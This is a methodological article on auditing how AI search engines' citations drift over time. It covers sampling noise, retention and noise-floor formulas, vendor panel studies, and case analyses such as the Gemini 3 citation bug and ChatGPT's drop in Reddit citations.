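| Profound | Domains, one month apart | AI Overviews 59.3%, ChatGPT 54.1%, Copilot 53.4%, Perplexity 40.5% |
| BrightEdge | Domains with any change in share, one week apart | 3.2% across five engines |

BrightEdge's figure is low because it counts every domain equally, and most domains receive few citations. Only 0.4% of the less-cited half of domains changed, compared with 90% of the 50 most-cited. The domains that changed received 57% of all citations.

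If the two figures for ChatGPT measured the same thing, its sources would be turning over faster in a week than in a month, which makes no sense. For AI Overviews, SISTRIX's 5% is the outlier. SISTRIX reports that 53% of AI Overview prompts kept exactly the same domains for all 17 weeks. But when Mehri and colleagues sent queries to AI Overviews repeatedly on the same day, one answer contained on average only 69% of the domains in another. SISTRIX rules out a measurement fault because the text of most of its stable answers kept changing while the domains stayed the same, but a data supplier that refreshed the text and reused an old source list would produce the same pattern. Some of SISTRIX's prompts were also very narrow, such as "019 agm battery start stop", and may have had few suitable sources.

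The 5% isn't a simple average over prompts either. SISTRIX says 19% of the AI Overview prompts replaced 46% of their domains each week, and these prompts alone would bring a simple average to about 9%.

None of these vendors reports a noise floor for its figures. A later Ahrefs study, *How Stable Are AI Citations?* (Makosiewicz and Guan, 2026), suggests how much this matters. It tracked 37,500 citations across ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Google. Half disappeared the next day, but most of those came back, and many had probably never fallen out of use.

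### Why one capture per date is not enough

*Don't Measure Once* supplies the missing baseline for how much source lists vary by chance. Its researchers collected answers from four engines to 32 German-language questions about products and services in Switzerland, daily for about 45 days in early 2026, then sent each question up to ten times within 24 hours. The Jaccard similarity between source lists averaged 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, depending on the topic, and 0.32 to 0.43 within a day. These ranges are so close that chance can account for nearly all of the daily turnover. The researchers removed answers without sources from the same-day comparison but apparently not from the daily one. Keeping those answers would lower the daily figures, so removing them from both comparisons would leave even less room for real change.

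Mehri and colleagues found much the same for ChatGPT when they ran 100 queries three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. Jaccard similarity between lists of cited domains averaged 0.304 between runs on the same occasion and 0.279 between days. If two lists are equally long, a similarity of 0.304 means that slightly more than half of the domains in the first are missing from the second. Much of the 74% weekly turnover that SISTRIX reports for ChatGPT would therefore probably appear even between captures made at the same time.

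Mehri and colleagues calculate the noise floor as the share of sources in one draw that appear again in a second draw on the same occasion:

N = average of |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁|

Retention is the same share for two occasions that are Δ days apart:

R(Δ) = average of |S(t) ∩ S(t + Δ)| / |S(t)|

S stands for the set of cited sources. Both formulas divide by only the length of the first list, so they give higher numbers than Jaccard similarity. Two lists of ten that share five sources have a retention of 0.5 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Retention below the noise floor is evidence of change.

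An answer may omit a source because the engine no longer uses it for that question, or because the engine still uses it but left it out this time. Membership means the engine is using the source for the question at that time. Inclusion probability, or π, is the chance that a source in use appears in any one draw. Suppose an engine uses a hospital's fluoride page all year, with π = 0.6. Each answer has a 40% chance of omitting the page, so an auditor with one draw per week would repeatedly record the hospital as leaving and returning.

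Mehri and colleagues use two simulated engines to show that adding more dates doesn't solve this. Both engines have a long-term set of sources that changes slowly, at the same rate. Engine A uses the whole set every day and shows each source in 60% of draws. In engine B, each source has an 80% chance of being available on a given day and, if available, appears in 75% of that day's draws.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
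|---|---|---|
| Retention after one day | 0.561 | 0.562 |
| Retention after eight days | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| Agreement on the same occasion | 0.600 | 0.750 |

In engine A, a source in the long-term set is available every day and appears in 60% of draws. In engine B, it is available on 80% of days and appears in 75% of draws on those days. The overall probability of appearing in a draw is 0.6 in both engines, so an auditor who takes one draw a day can't tell them apart, however many days of data they collect. A second draw on the same day can distinguish them. If a source appears in the first draw, it must be available that day, so it appears in the second draw 75% of the time in engine B, compared with 60% in engine A. Without the second draw, an auditor might wrongly conclude that engine A's available sources change daily, or miss the daily changes in engine B.

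Sampling once a day can still reveal slow change. For both engines, the share of sources cited again falls from about 56% after one day to about 38% after eight, and all of that drop comes from the long-term set. But one sample a day can't show how much of the 44% missing after one day is due to chance.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower the estimated rate at which sources drop out. Mehri and colleagues followed 4,471 query-domain pairs through eight rounds of a July 2026 panel of AI Overviews. In 3,506 of 7,673 cases, a domain that appeared in one round was missing from the next, a raw exit rate of 0.457. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats whether the engine uses a domain as a hidden state that each answer reveals imperfectly. The estimated exit rate fell to 0.0445 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.059), which suggests that the engine still used the source in about nine in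 ten apparent exits.

According to the paper, the corrected rate depends on how often a source in use goes missing, which was estimated from a separate panel with same-day repeats. The internal review of that part of the model was not finished. The broader conclusion, that most of the observed turnover is chance, depends less on the exact figure.

These methods assume that two draws on one occasion are independent. If the engine or the data supplier returns a stored copy, the draws will match, the similarity used as the noise floor will be too high, and ordinary variation between dates will look like change. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a possible case from a panel of 15 prompts run by Aiso, another company in this business. The source lists from 4 and 5 June 2026 were exact duplicates, but those from 5 and 6 June had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.33. Tannenbaum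 could not tell whether the duplicates came from caching, reused data or answers that happened to be identical, and left them out of the analysis. An auditor can reduce this risk by spacing the draws out and checking how many match word for word.

The number of draws also limits what an auditor can say about a missing source. If a source is absent from n draws, the highest inclusion probability that still fits at the 95% level is

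1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 95% for one draw, 63% for three and 26% for ten. Three answers that omit the health agency therefore don't show that an engine has stopped citing it. *Don't Measure Once* recommends at least eight runs per question per day to track sources.

Pooling the draws from one occasion into a single list makes a source more likely to appear in it. If each draw cites a source in use with probability π, the source appears at least once in k draws with probability 1 − (1 − π)^k. For π = 0.6, that is 60% with one draw and 94% with three. If an auditor switched from one draw to three halfway through a year and compared the pooled lists, the sources would seem to become much steadier even though the engine had not changed. This probably helps explain the puzzling figures for ChatGPT, since Profound compared three-day periods and SISTRIX compared single captures.

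### A panel in which an odd first day looked like decay

Mehri and colleagues designed their product on the assumption that an engine would keep citing individual web addresses long enough for clients to act on the results. They tested this with their six-day panel of 100 AI Overviews queries, all commercial and without brand names. Before analysing the answers, they registered a rule for deciding whether the assumption held. It did not. They published the verdict as "stale on arrival" and changed the product.

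Retention of cited web addresses seemed at first to decline clearly. It was 0.478 after eight days, below the noise floor of 0.664, and a fitted curve gave the addresses a half-life of 30 days.

A re-analysis then found that the first day had unusually little in common with every other day, whatever the gap between them. The schedule turned this oddity into an apparent trend. The team had collected answers on days 0, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, which gives 15 pairs of days:

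| Gap in days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of days | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs that include day 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair of days at the two longest gaps includes the first day. Suppose, as an invented example, that overlap does not decay over time. Any two later days share 55% of their sources, but the first day shares only 48% with each of them. A straight line fitted to the 15 pairs would still fall by about 0.65 percentage points per day, and extending it would predict a loss of 18 points in four weeks.

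In the real panel, retention of web addresses fell by 1.04 points per day. When the re-analysis treated pairs that included the first day separately, the decline shrank to 0.35 points per day. For domains it shrank from 0.64 to 0.02 points, so the panel contains almost no evidence that the cited websites changed during those eight days. It is unknown why the first day differed, but an update at Google, a fault at the data supplier or a news event could each explain it.

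Another weakness of the half-life was that a curve on which every source eventually disappears fitted the data about as well as one on which some sources stay permanently, though their one-year forecasts would be very different. In simulations, Mehri and colleagues forecast retention after 28 days from six days of data. The curve without permanent sources typically gave about half the true value. The curve with permanent sources was roughly right on average, but its forecasts ranged from 28% to 194% of the true value. With 21 days of data, that range narrowed to between 83% and 116%.

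They had also planned to divide retention (R) by the noise floor (N) because they thought this would make the forecast cautious. But log(R/N) equals log R − log N, so dividing by a constant moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope, and therefore doesn't change the half-life.

The panel did produce one useful result that needs no curve. It shows how often a source appeared on the last day, depending on how many of the first three days it had appeared on:

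| Appeared on | Domains present on last day | Web addresses present on last day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of the first 3 days | 18% | 15% |
| 2 of the first 3 days | 55% | 52% |
| All 3 | 84% | 82% |

Losing a source that used to appear every time is therefore much stronger evidence of change than losing one seen once. The table also shows that pages lasted almost as well as websites once both had appeared on three days, contrary to the common belief that websites keep appearing while pages do not.

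SISTRIX similarly divides the domains in AI Mode answers into a stable "core" and a "carousel", 89% of which changes every week. Some of that change may only reflect sampling. A source with a constant 10% chance of being cited in each answer would appear in about two of 17 weekly captures, and would look like a temporary addition both times.

### Why more questions do not cancel out a bad day

Adding questions seems the obvious way to make such a panel more reliable. It averages out the noise in individual questions, but whatever makes a day unusual can affect all the questions at once. Mehri and colleagues write the retention of one question between days s and t as

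R = f(t − s) + u(s) + u(t) + ε

Here f is the true retention for that gap, u is the shift that all questions share on a given day, and ε is the remaining noise. If σᵤ and σ are the standard deviations of u and ε, the average over n questions for one pair of days has the variance

2σᵤ² + σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In their simulation, σᵤ is 4 percentage points and σ is 25 points, which gives these standard errors:

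| Questions | Error from individual questions | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,600 | 0.6 points | 5.7 points |

A margin of error calculated by resampling the questions reflects only the middle column. In the simulation, 95% intervals calculated this way for retention after one day contained the true value 76% of the time with 25 questions, but only 16% of the time with 1,600 questions, where the intervals were much narrower.

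A huge number of prompts can therefore give a false sense of precision. Profound used about 80,000 per engine, but its main result compares only two periods, so an outage or a new model in either one could affect the whole figure. SISTRIX's data are better in this respect because they cover 17 weeks, which allows 16 week-to-week comparisons.

Sampling more dates reduces the error. With ten pairs of days that share no dates, the part caused by daily shifts falls from 5.7 to 1.8 points. The auditor has to measure each time gap of interest several times, from different starting dates, so a panel measuring change over three months has to run for much longer than three months. The auditor also has to calculate the margin of error by resampling dates as well as questions.

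### What an interval from one day can and cannot tell

In February 2026, Ronald Sielinski of the company IQRush sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT, once a day for nine days. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) uses a bootstrap to calculate an interval for each website's share of citations. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from one day's responses, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the share. The middle 95% of the shares from 1,000 such samples form the interval.

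In one sample of SearchGPT's answers about running gear, Tom's Guide had 9.5% of the citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (interval 4.0% to 8.0%). Sielinski treats this as statistically indistinguishable from a tie because the intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. If the two errors are roughly independent, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. When Sielinski repeated the queries 25 times, ten minutes apart, Tom's Guide was the most-cited site, with a fairly steady share of 9.4% to 12.5%, so its lead was probably real.

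Such an interval can also be badly wrong. On the first day, nationalgeographic.com received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%. It received almost none on every later day, and its nine-day average was 0.5%. Sielinski points out that one interval in 20 should miss by chance, but this one missed by about six standard errors. Something was different that day, and resampling that day's answers could not have revealed it.

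Sielinski also compared each day's ranking of the cited websites with the next day's. For Gemini's answers about bird feeders, the correlation averaged 0.87 between neighbouring days but was only 0.69 between the first day and the ninth, which is consistent with slow drift.

However, the 0.69 comes from a single pair of days, both unusual. The first was the day when National Geographic briefly ranked near the top. On the ninth, Gemini averaged 51 citations per answer, compared with 40 to 43 on the other days. The correlation fell less on the other two topics, from 0.81 to 0.73 for multivitamins and from 0.91 to 0.90 for running gear.

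For an interval five points wide, Sielinski needed about 40 to 50 queries on most topics with Gemini, about 100 with Perplexity and at least 150 with SearchGPT. Sielinski recommends fixing the number in advance because the interval sometimes narrows and then widens again as more answers arrive. Someone who stops as soon as it looks narrow enough may stop when it is only temporarily narrow.

### Ninety days of daily answers

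Collecting answers over a longer period reduces the influence of any one unusual day. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity once a day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They collected 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations.

Citations in single answers were very noisy. When the researchers repeated the questions in a separate test, the pages that OpenAI's model cited in two runs on the same day overlapped by only 15%. Citation totals over many questions and days were much steadier. The number of times the engines cited a page on odd days correlated at 0.82 with the number on even days.

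That correlation doesn't show that citations were stable over time. Odd and even days are both spread across the whole period, so a page that an engine cited constantly in July and never in September would have similar totals for each. To look for drift, Chen and Koudas divided the period into six two-week windows. They calculated how much of the variation in citation counts among pages on the same website was shared between two windows. For an internet provider with five help pages, for example, this shows whether the pages an engine cited most in July were still the ones it cited most in September.

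| Shared variation | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one window | 63–67% | 63–67% | 63–67% |
| Two weeks later | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks later | 14% | 29% | 0% |

(The first row is the range for all three engines.)

The 14% means that citation counts from the first two weeks were of little use for predicting which pages of a website ChatGPT would favour in early September. None of these percentages measures retention, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT still cited 14% of its earlier sources. A website could keep all of its citations even if ChatGPT changed which of the site's pages it cited most. SISTRIX gives an example from its own panel, in which the film database imdb.com remained a source for "action adventure movie" but the cited page changed from one week to the next.

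The fall over ten weeks is less certain than the fall over two, because five pairs of windows are two weeks apart but only the first and sixth are ten weeks apart. Anything unusual in the first window would therefore affect the ten-week figure. Each window averages over 14 days, though, which makes it much more reliable than the single first day that misled Mehri and colleagues.

In a separate test, Chen and Koudas repeated the questions on several days up to 7 October and recorded which pages OpenAI's search returned. These search results explained 42% of the variation in citations from the panel's last days but only 14% in its first two weeks. Steady drift would produce this difference, so the test gives some support for it, though the 14% again depends on the first window.

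The figures for two engines have further problems. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers, so its figures come from the remaining 4%. Gemini answered only some of the questions until 25 July, so its early windows may be less comparable with its later ones.

Chen and Koudas also ran all three models through APIs, and for two of the engines they used small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on a test in which the API matched the websites that ChatGPT cited more often than it matched the exact pages. Chen and Koudas's panel measures pages through the API, so it is fairly weak evidence about the pages that people see in the ChatGPT app.

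### How small daily changes add up

The sources an engine cites can seem unchanged from one day to the next and still be mostly different a few months later. In this invented example, an engine replaces 1.5% of its sources each day and never returns to the old ones. Each source in use appears in 60% of draws.

| Time since first draw | First-day sources still in use | Retention between single draws |
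|---|---|---|
| Same occasion | 100% | 60.0% |
| 1 day | 98.5% | 59.1% |
| 7 days | 90.0% | 54.0% |
| 28 days | 65.5% | 39.3% |
| 90 days | 25.7% | 15.4% |

A chart comparing each day with the day before would stay at 59.1% all year, only 0.9 points below the noise floor. An auditor would need about 24,000 cited sources in each comparison to detect that gap at two standard errors, and daily shifts as large as those in the simulation by Mehri and colleagues would still hide it. After 28 days the gap is nearly 21 points, and without daily shifts, fewer than 50 cited sources would be enough to detect it.

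The corrected exit rate for AI Overviews would add up in the same way. At 4.45% per round, half of the sources would be gone after about 15 rounds if none came back.

Profound's figures also fit slow replacement. Turnover was about 40% to 60% between June and July 2025, and 70% to 90% between January and July. Chance raises both figures but should raise them by about the same amount, so the difference between them suggests real change. This inference holds only if the company collected its January data the same way and neither period was unusual.

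SISTRIX found no clear trend in weekly turnover over 17 weeks. An engine could produce a constant weekly rate by drawing at random from the same set of sources or by steadily replacing them with new ones. Comparing each week with the first would distinguish the two cases, and SISTRIX already has the captures to do this.

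## Finding out why cited sources changed

A website can drop out of an engine's citations because the engine stopped displaying sources, a search supplier changed its service, the auditor's software began reading pages differently, or the website took the page down. These causes all look the same in a list of citations. People who track citations have run into most of them and have sometimes misidentified the cause.

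### A new model and a bug in the same week

Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews on 27 January 2026. SE Ranking, which sells search tracking, captured AI Overviews for 100,000 US keywords on 5 January and again on 29 January. Khromova (2026), in *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews*, reports that the share without any sources rose from 0.11% to 10.63% between the two captures. After the search specialist Lily Ray posted examples, a Google vice president replied on 4 February that this was a bug and Google was working on a fix (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations*, 2026).

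Khromova could not tell how much of the change came from the bug and how much from the new model. SE Ranking therefore captured the keywords once more in February, after the fix. Deda (2026), in *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews*, gives the results:

| | 5 January, old model | 29 January, new model and bug | February, new model after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords with an AI Overview | 60.85% | 55.21% | 59.73% |
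| AI Overviews without sources | 0.11% | 10.63% | 1.27% |
| Average sources per answer | 11.55 | 12.1 | 15.22 |
| Different websites cited | 89,262 | 14% fewer | 97,574 |

If Google removed the bug completely and nothing else changed, the bug caused about 9.4 percentage points of the rise in answers without sources and the new model about 1.2. Deda suggests that 1.27% may be the new normal level, but it could also be a remnant of the bug.

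The first report found a 14% fall in the number of cited websites and concluded that the pool was shrinking, though its own counts of lost and new websites imply a fall of 12%. By February the fall had become a rise of 9.3%, and Deda concluded that Gemini 3 draws on a more diverse set of publishers. Neither conclusion is safe, because an engine that shows more citations will usually cite more websites. Multiplying the number of answers with sources by the average number of sources per answer gives about 15% fewer citations on 29 January than on 5 January, and about 28% more in February, so the number of websites grew much more slowly than the number of citations.

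Deda also reports that citations became more concentrated on a few websites in 15 of 20 subject areas. But the February figures for all 20 areas are identical to the ones Khromova published for 29 January, so someone probably reused the old table.

According to Deda, Gemini 3 "removed" 42.4% of the websites that AI Overviews had cited before. Almost all of these websites had very few citations, and the same-day repeats by Mehri and colleagues showed that such websites come and go by chance. SE Ranking had also captured results for its keywords in November and December 2025. Comparing those two captures would show how many websites normally disappear in a month, and only losses beyond that number could be due to Gemini 3.

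The firm counted only the sources in the panel to the right of the answer, not the links within the text. An answer with no panel may still be based on a dozen web pages. Unless the auditor records missing panels separately, a display fault will look like a drop in citations for thousands of websites.

Something similar happened in September 2026, when users noticed that Google's AI Mode cited far fewer sources with the new Gemini 3.8 Flash model. Fernandez (2026) reports in *AI Mode on Gemini 3.8 Flash is showing fewer citations* that Google's Robby Stein said this "isn't working as intended" and promised a fix. When citations fall on the day of a release, it helps to capture the panel again a few weeks later before concluding that the drop is a lasting feature of the new model.

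### Reddit and the missing 100 results

Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025), which tracked 230,000 prompts weekly for 13 weeks, found that ChatGPT cited the discussion site Reddit in nearly 60% of its responses in early August 2025 but only about 10% by mid-September. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) measures Reddit's share of all ChatGPT citations instead and describes a proportionally similar fall, from roughly 10% to 2%. Reddit's stock lost more than a tenth of its value.

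OpenAI did not explain the drop in Reddit citations, but many search specialists attributed it to a change at Google. Around 11 September, Google had stopped supporting "num=100", a setting that returned 100 search results at once. If the companies that sell search results to OpenAI had relied on the setting, they would have lost easy access to Google's lower results, where Reddit threads often appear. The growth adviser Kevin Indig considered this explanation likely but not certain, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*.

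Losing Google results 21 to 100 doesn't fit the size of these drops well. Semrush found that only 34% of Reddit's Google rankings were in those positions. If ChatGPT had lost all of those pages, Reddit should have fallen from 60% of responses to about 40%, but it fell to 10%. This estimate assumes that ChatGPT drew evenly on high and low results, and it may have relied more on the low ones. But Wikipedia also fell at the same time, from about 55% of responses to less than 20%, and it should hardly have been affected because it usually ranks near the top of Google.

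Semrush saw no comparable collapse in Google's AI Mode or in Perplexity. That makes a cause at Reddit, such as a block on all AI companies, unlikely and points to ChatGPT or its suppliers. Sergei Rogulin of Semrush believes the main reason was an attempt to avoid citing certain websites too often, which made ChatGPT harder to manipulate. This would explain why citations of Reddit and Wikipedia fell together while those of Forbes and Medium rose. But a new search supplier or ranking method could have had the same effect, and Rogulin offers no direct evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

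The link to Google's setting therefore rests on little more than timing, and an auditor shouldn't report the setting as the cause. Someone could have tested the theory by sending the same questions to several commercial search services every week and recording the results. A sudden loss of Reddit pages from those results in mid-September would have supported the theory. It would have been strong evidence against the theory if Reddit had stayed in the results while ChatGPT stopped citing it.

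### A parser that finds more citations

In July 2025, Ahrefs reported that about 76% of the pages cited in AI Overviews also ranked among Google's top 10 results for the same search. Linehan (2026), in *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10*, put the figure at 38%, based on 863,000 keywords and 4 million cited addresses. Between the two studies, Ahrefs improved its parser to find more of the citations on a captured page. Linehan mentions this but still compares the two figures and suggests that Google has come to rely more on fan-out searches. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply* points out that the two datasets aren't directly comparable because the parser changed.

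For the parser to explain the whole drop, the true share must have been 38% both times. The old parser must then have missed at least half of all citations, because otherwise the top-10 pages it found would alone make up more than 38% of the total. If it found exactly half, every citation it missed would have to be outside the top 10, which is hard to believe. If it found only a quarter, about 25% of the missed citations would have to be in the top 10, which is much more plausible. A parser that read only the three sources visible without a click, out of twelve, would find a quarter. Linehan doesn't report how many citations the old parser missed, so nobody can tell how much Google changed.

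Other companies' figures don't establish whether the decline that Ahrefs reported is real. In February 2026, SE Ranking found that 19% of AI Overview sources were in the top 10 search results, and BrightEdge found about 17%. Ahrefs' figure from the following month is twice as high, so the difference between companies is as large as the change that Ahrefs reported over eight months. BrightEdge had measured 54% in October 2025, which is some evidence of a real decline if it used the same method both times.

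Ahrefs could resolve the question if it has kept the pages it captured in July 2025. Running the new parser on them would give a figure comparable with the one from 2026, and running both parsers on the same pages would show what the upgrade changed.

### Deleted pages that engines kept citing

When a change on the web alters an engine's citations, the auditor rarely knows when that change happened or when the engine picked it up. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) controlled when their test pages appeared and disappeared. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on public websites, nine on each of three topics. One topic was a concept they had invented, so any page an engine cited about it was almost certainly theirs. They questioned ten AI search services about the topics every day for 15 days, and deleted all the articles after the measurements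 on Day 11.

The services picked up the new pages at very different speeds. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, cited articles about the invented concept on the first day and reached 34 citations by Day 10. ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin built up more slowly, between Days 3 and 5. Alibaba's Qwen never cited articles about the invented concept, but it cited articles on both other topics on Day 1.

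Deleting the articles reduced the citations but did not end them. Citations of the articles on a matter of opinion had stopped by Day 12, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the invented concept on all four remaining days. Qwen cited the articles on the third topic, an invented product, before the deletion, and Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao cited them afterwards. Liu and colleagues think the services were using stored copies or outdated search indexes.

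One change on the web can reach different engines days apart. If a hospital removes its fluoride page on a Monday, one engine might stop citing it on Tuesday and another the following week. An auditor who saw those two dates might look for two separate causes, or look for a change on the web on the second date and find none. An engine may also keep citing a page that no longer exists, so the auditor has to fetch the cited pages as well as record their addresses.

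The timings after the deletion are less reliable than those before it. The team put each prompt to each service only once a day, so some of the fall could be chance. They also deleted every article, leaving none online for comparison, so some of it could be the normal decline of pages that are no longer new. Four days is too short to show how long a deleted page can last. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so the engines had nothing to replace the deleted articles with. They might drop a deleted page sooner for a common subject such as fluoride.

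### Splitting a change between fan-out and selection

Even if the web stays the same, an engine can lose a source in two ways. It may run different searches, or it may run the same searches and choose differently from what they return. Mehri and colleagues express this as an equation. Let θ be the probability that the engine cites a given source in answer to a question. F(Q) is the probability that the engine turns the question into the set of searches Q, and h(Q) is the probability that it cites the source after running those searches. Then

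θ = sum over all Q of F(Q) × h(Q)

and the change between an earlier date 1 and a later date 2 is

θ₂ − θ₁ = sum of [F₂(Q) − F₁(Q)] × h₂(Q) + sum of F₁(Q) × [h₂(Q) − h₁(Q)]

The first sum is the part of the change due to changed fan-out. The second is the part due to changed selection given the fan-out, which covers everything after the searches are chosen: the search index, its ranking, the pages, the model's choice and the display.

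As an invented example, suppose an engine answers the fluoride question by searching either for official guidelines or for risks. In January it searches for guidelines 70% of the time. It cites the health agency in 80% of answers after a guidelines search and in 30% after a risks search, or 65% overall. By June the overall figure has fallen to 40%. At least three different histories would produce that number:

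| | Searches for guidelines | Cites agency after guidelines search | Cites agency after risks search | Cites agency overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| June, both changed | 40% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| June, only fan-out changed | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| June, only selection changed | 70% | 55% | 5% | 40% |

In the row where both changed, the fan-out part is (0.4 − 0.7) × 0.7 + (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.2, or −15 points. The selection part is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.3), or −10 points. An auditor who sees only the answers knows only the last column. More draws would make the 65% and 40% estimates more precise, but could not show which row describes what happened.

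To do the calculation, the auditor would need to know every search behind every answer. Google doesn't disclose the searches behind AI Overviews, and the lists that ChatGPT exposes are incomplete. The pages that an engine found and rejected are just as hard to see. Mehri and colleagues planned a study around a field in Perplexity's API called "search_results", which they thought listed the pages the engine had considered citing. In all 77 responses they had captured, the field was identical to the list of citations, so they withdrew the design. They had noted the match in an earlier study but left the warning out of later internal documents.

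In August 2026, outsiders saw ChatGPT's fan-out change but could not explain the fall in Reddit citations that followed. The tracking company Promptwatch found that on 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's visible searches restricted to one named website rose from 0.37% to 16.8%, and the average number of searches per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations, which had averaged 3.83%, fell to around 2.5% that day and to about 0.5% from 14 August. Several outlets blamed the restricted searches.

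Promptwatch's figures only weakly support that. They imply that unrestricted searches rose from about 1.08 to 1.52 per answer, so the restricted searches were added to them rather than replacing them. If every search produced the same number of citations and no restricted search targeted Reddit, Reddit's share of citations would have fallen only from 3.8% to about 3.2%. Search Engine Journal noted that the share of restricted searches stayed level on 14 August, when the larger drop occurred.

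Other trackers disagree about what happened on 8 August. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* reports that the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, but leaves open whether ChatGPT was doing more research or disclosing more of it. Dejan, which had collected 196,692 of OpenAI's fan-out searches, found almost no restricted ones in August and no change on that date. It suspects that the type of prompt explains the difference. If so, two trackers using different types of prompt could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same engine on the same day.

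The fall in Reddit citations has other possible causes. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, notes that OpenAI announced a ChatGPT model update on 6 August. Willison looked for a new instruction about Reddit in leaked system prompts and found none. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* mentions that part of Reddit began to require a login in July. *ChatGPT*, a running log of how the service retrieves sources, records that ChatGPT's search calls changed format in mid-August and that a field called "search_queries" disappeared, which could have disrupted any tracking tool that relied on it. Promptwatch has not ruled out a fault in its data. It also measured smaller falls for Reddit in Google's AI Overviews (11%) and AI Mode (31%), according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), so part of the cause may lie outside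 OpenAI.

Promptwatch could narrow down the cause by comparing answers from before and after 8 August, using only those with a single visible, unrestricted search. If Reddit's share fell just as far in those answers, the restricted searches were probably not responsible. Hidden searches could still distort the comparison, but the company already has the data to make it.

### Replaying an answer with frozen sources

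An auditor can remove the effects of fan-out and search by choosing which pages the model receives. As with restoring Grok's old system prompts, the auditor reuses a saved component, in this case the retrieved material. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions with a commercial search tool, and archived every search and every text returned. They then chose 113 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair came from the same search and supported the same fact, so the model could reasonably have cited either.

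For each trial, the researchers restored the saved conversation, turned live search off and changed one declared element, either the order of the two documents or the layout of one of them. They then had the model write its final answer again. A program compared the altered conversation with the original and would have stopped the trial if anything else had changed. All 452 trials passed this check.

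GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the search results, but only 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Most of this 42.3-point gap probably exists because search engines put better documents first. In the replay, moving a document above its rival raised its chance of being cited by just 7.9 points, and in a further 56 pairs by 0.0 points. The comparison isn't exact, since few of the swaps moved a document all the way from fifth place to first. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a page lost its citation just because it slipped a few places in the ranking.

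Layout had a clearer effect. When a document presented its facts under headings and in lists rather than in continuous prose, the model cited it an average of 0.5 more times per answer. The share of answers that cited it at all changed by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Engines convert web pages to plain text before a model reads them, and the conversion can keep or lose headings and lists. An engine could therefore shift citations from one site to another by updating its converter, even if the web, the ranking and the model stayed the same.

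To trace drift this way, an auditor would save the pages retrieved in January and give them to the model again in June. If the citations differed by more than chance would explain, the cause would have to be the model or the way its provider runs it, because the searches and pages would be the same. The auditor could then give the June model both January's and June's pages to see how much the new material affected the citations.

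One replay per date is not enough. When Selvam and Ghosh reran 120 trials with nothing changed, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a document flipped. An auditor who replayed January's pages once in January and once in June would see about as many flips even if the model had stayed the same. Several runs on each date would show how much citations vary when nothing has changed.

A replay with frozen sources also can't show whether the engine would still find a page or which further searches it would have run. Outsiders generally can't insert saved pages into ChatGPT's own search or AI Overviews, so they have to build a substitute from a model's API and a separate search tool. Results from the substitute may not carry over to the real product, or even to another model. When Selvam and Ghosh gave the same saved conversations to Grok 4.3, only 44.7% of its first responses followed the required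 citation format, and its citation decisions matched those of GPT-5.4 69.9% of the time.

### What publishers' server logs add

Publishers have evidence about the live engine that other outsiders lack. If the engine fetches a page while preparing an answer, the publisher's server logs the request before the answer appears. Mehri and colleagues recommend asking site owners for these logs, because the logs don't depend on what the engine later displays.

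Suppose that an engine stops citing the hospital's fluoride page in March. The hospital's log could narrow down the cause:

| Requests from the engine after March | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Continue and succeed | The engine still finds the page but no longer credits it |
| Continue but meet an error or a login page | The hospital changed its website |
| Stop | The engine runs other searches, its index or ranking changed, or it now uses a stored copy |

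A request doesn't prove that the model used the page, and some engines don't fetch pages at answer time. The number of requests also depends on what all the engine's users are asking, so it can fall because the public has lost interest in fluoride. The auditor can reduce this problem by matching the log against the exact times the panel ran. A missing request is weaker evidence than a recorded one, since Doubao cited articles that were no longer there to fetch.

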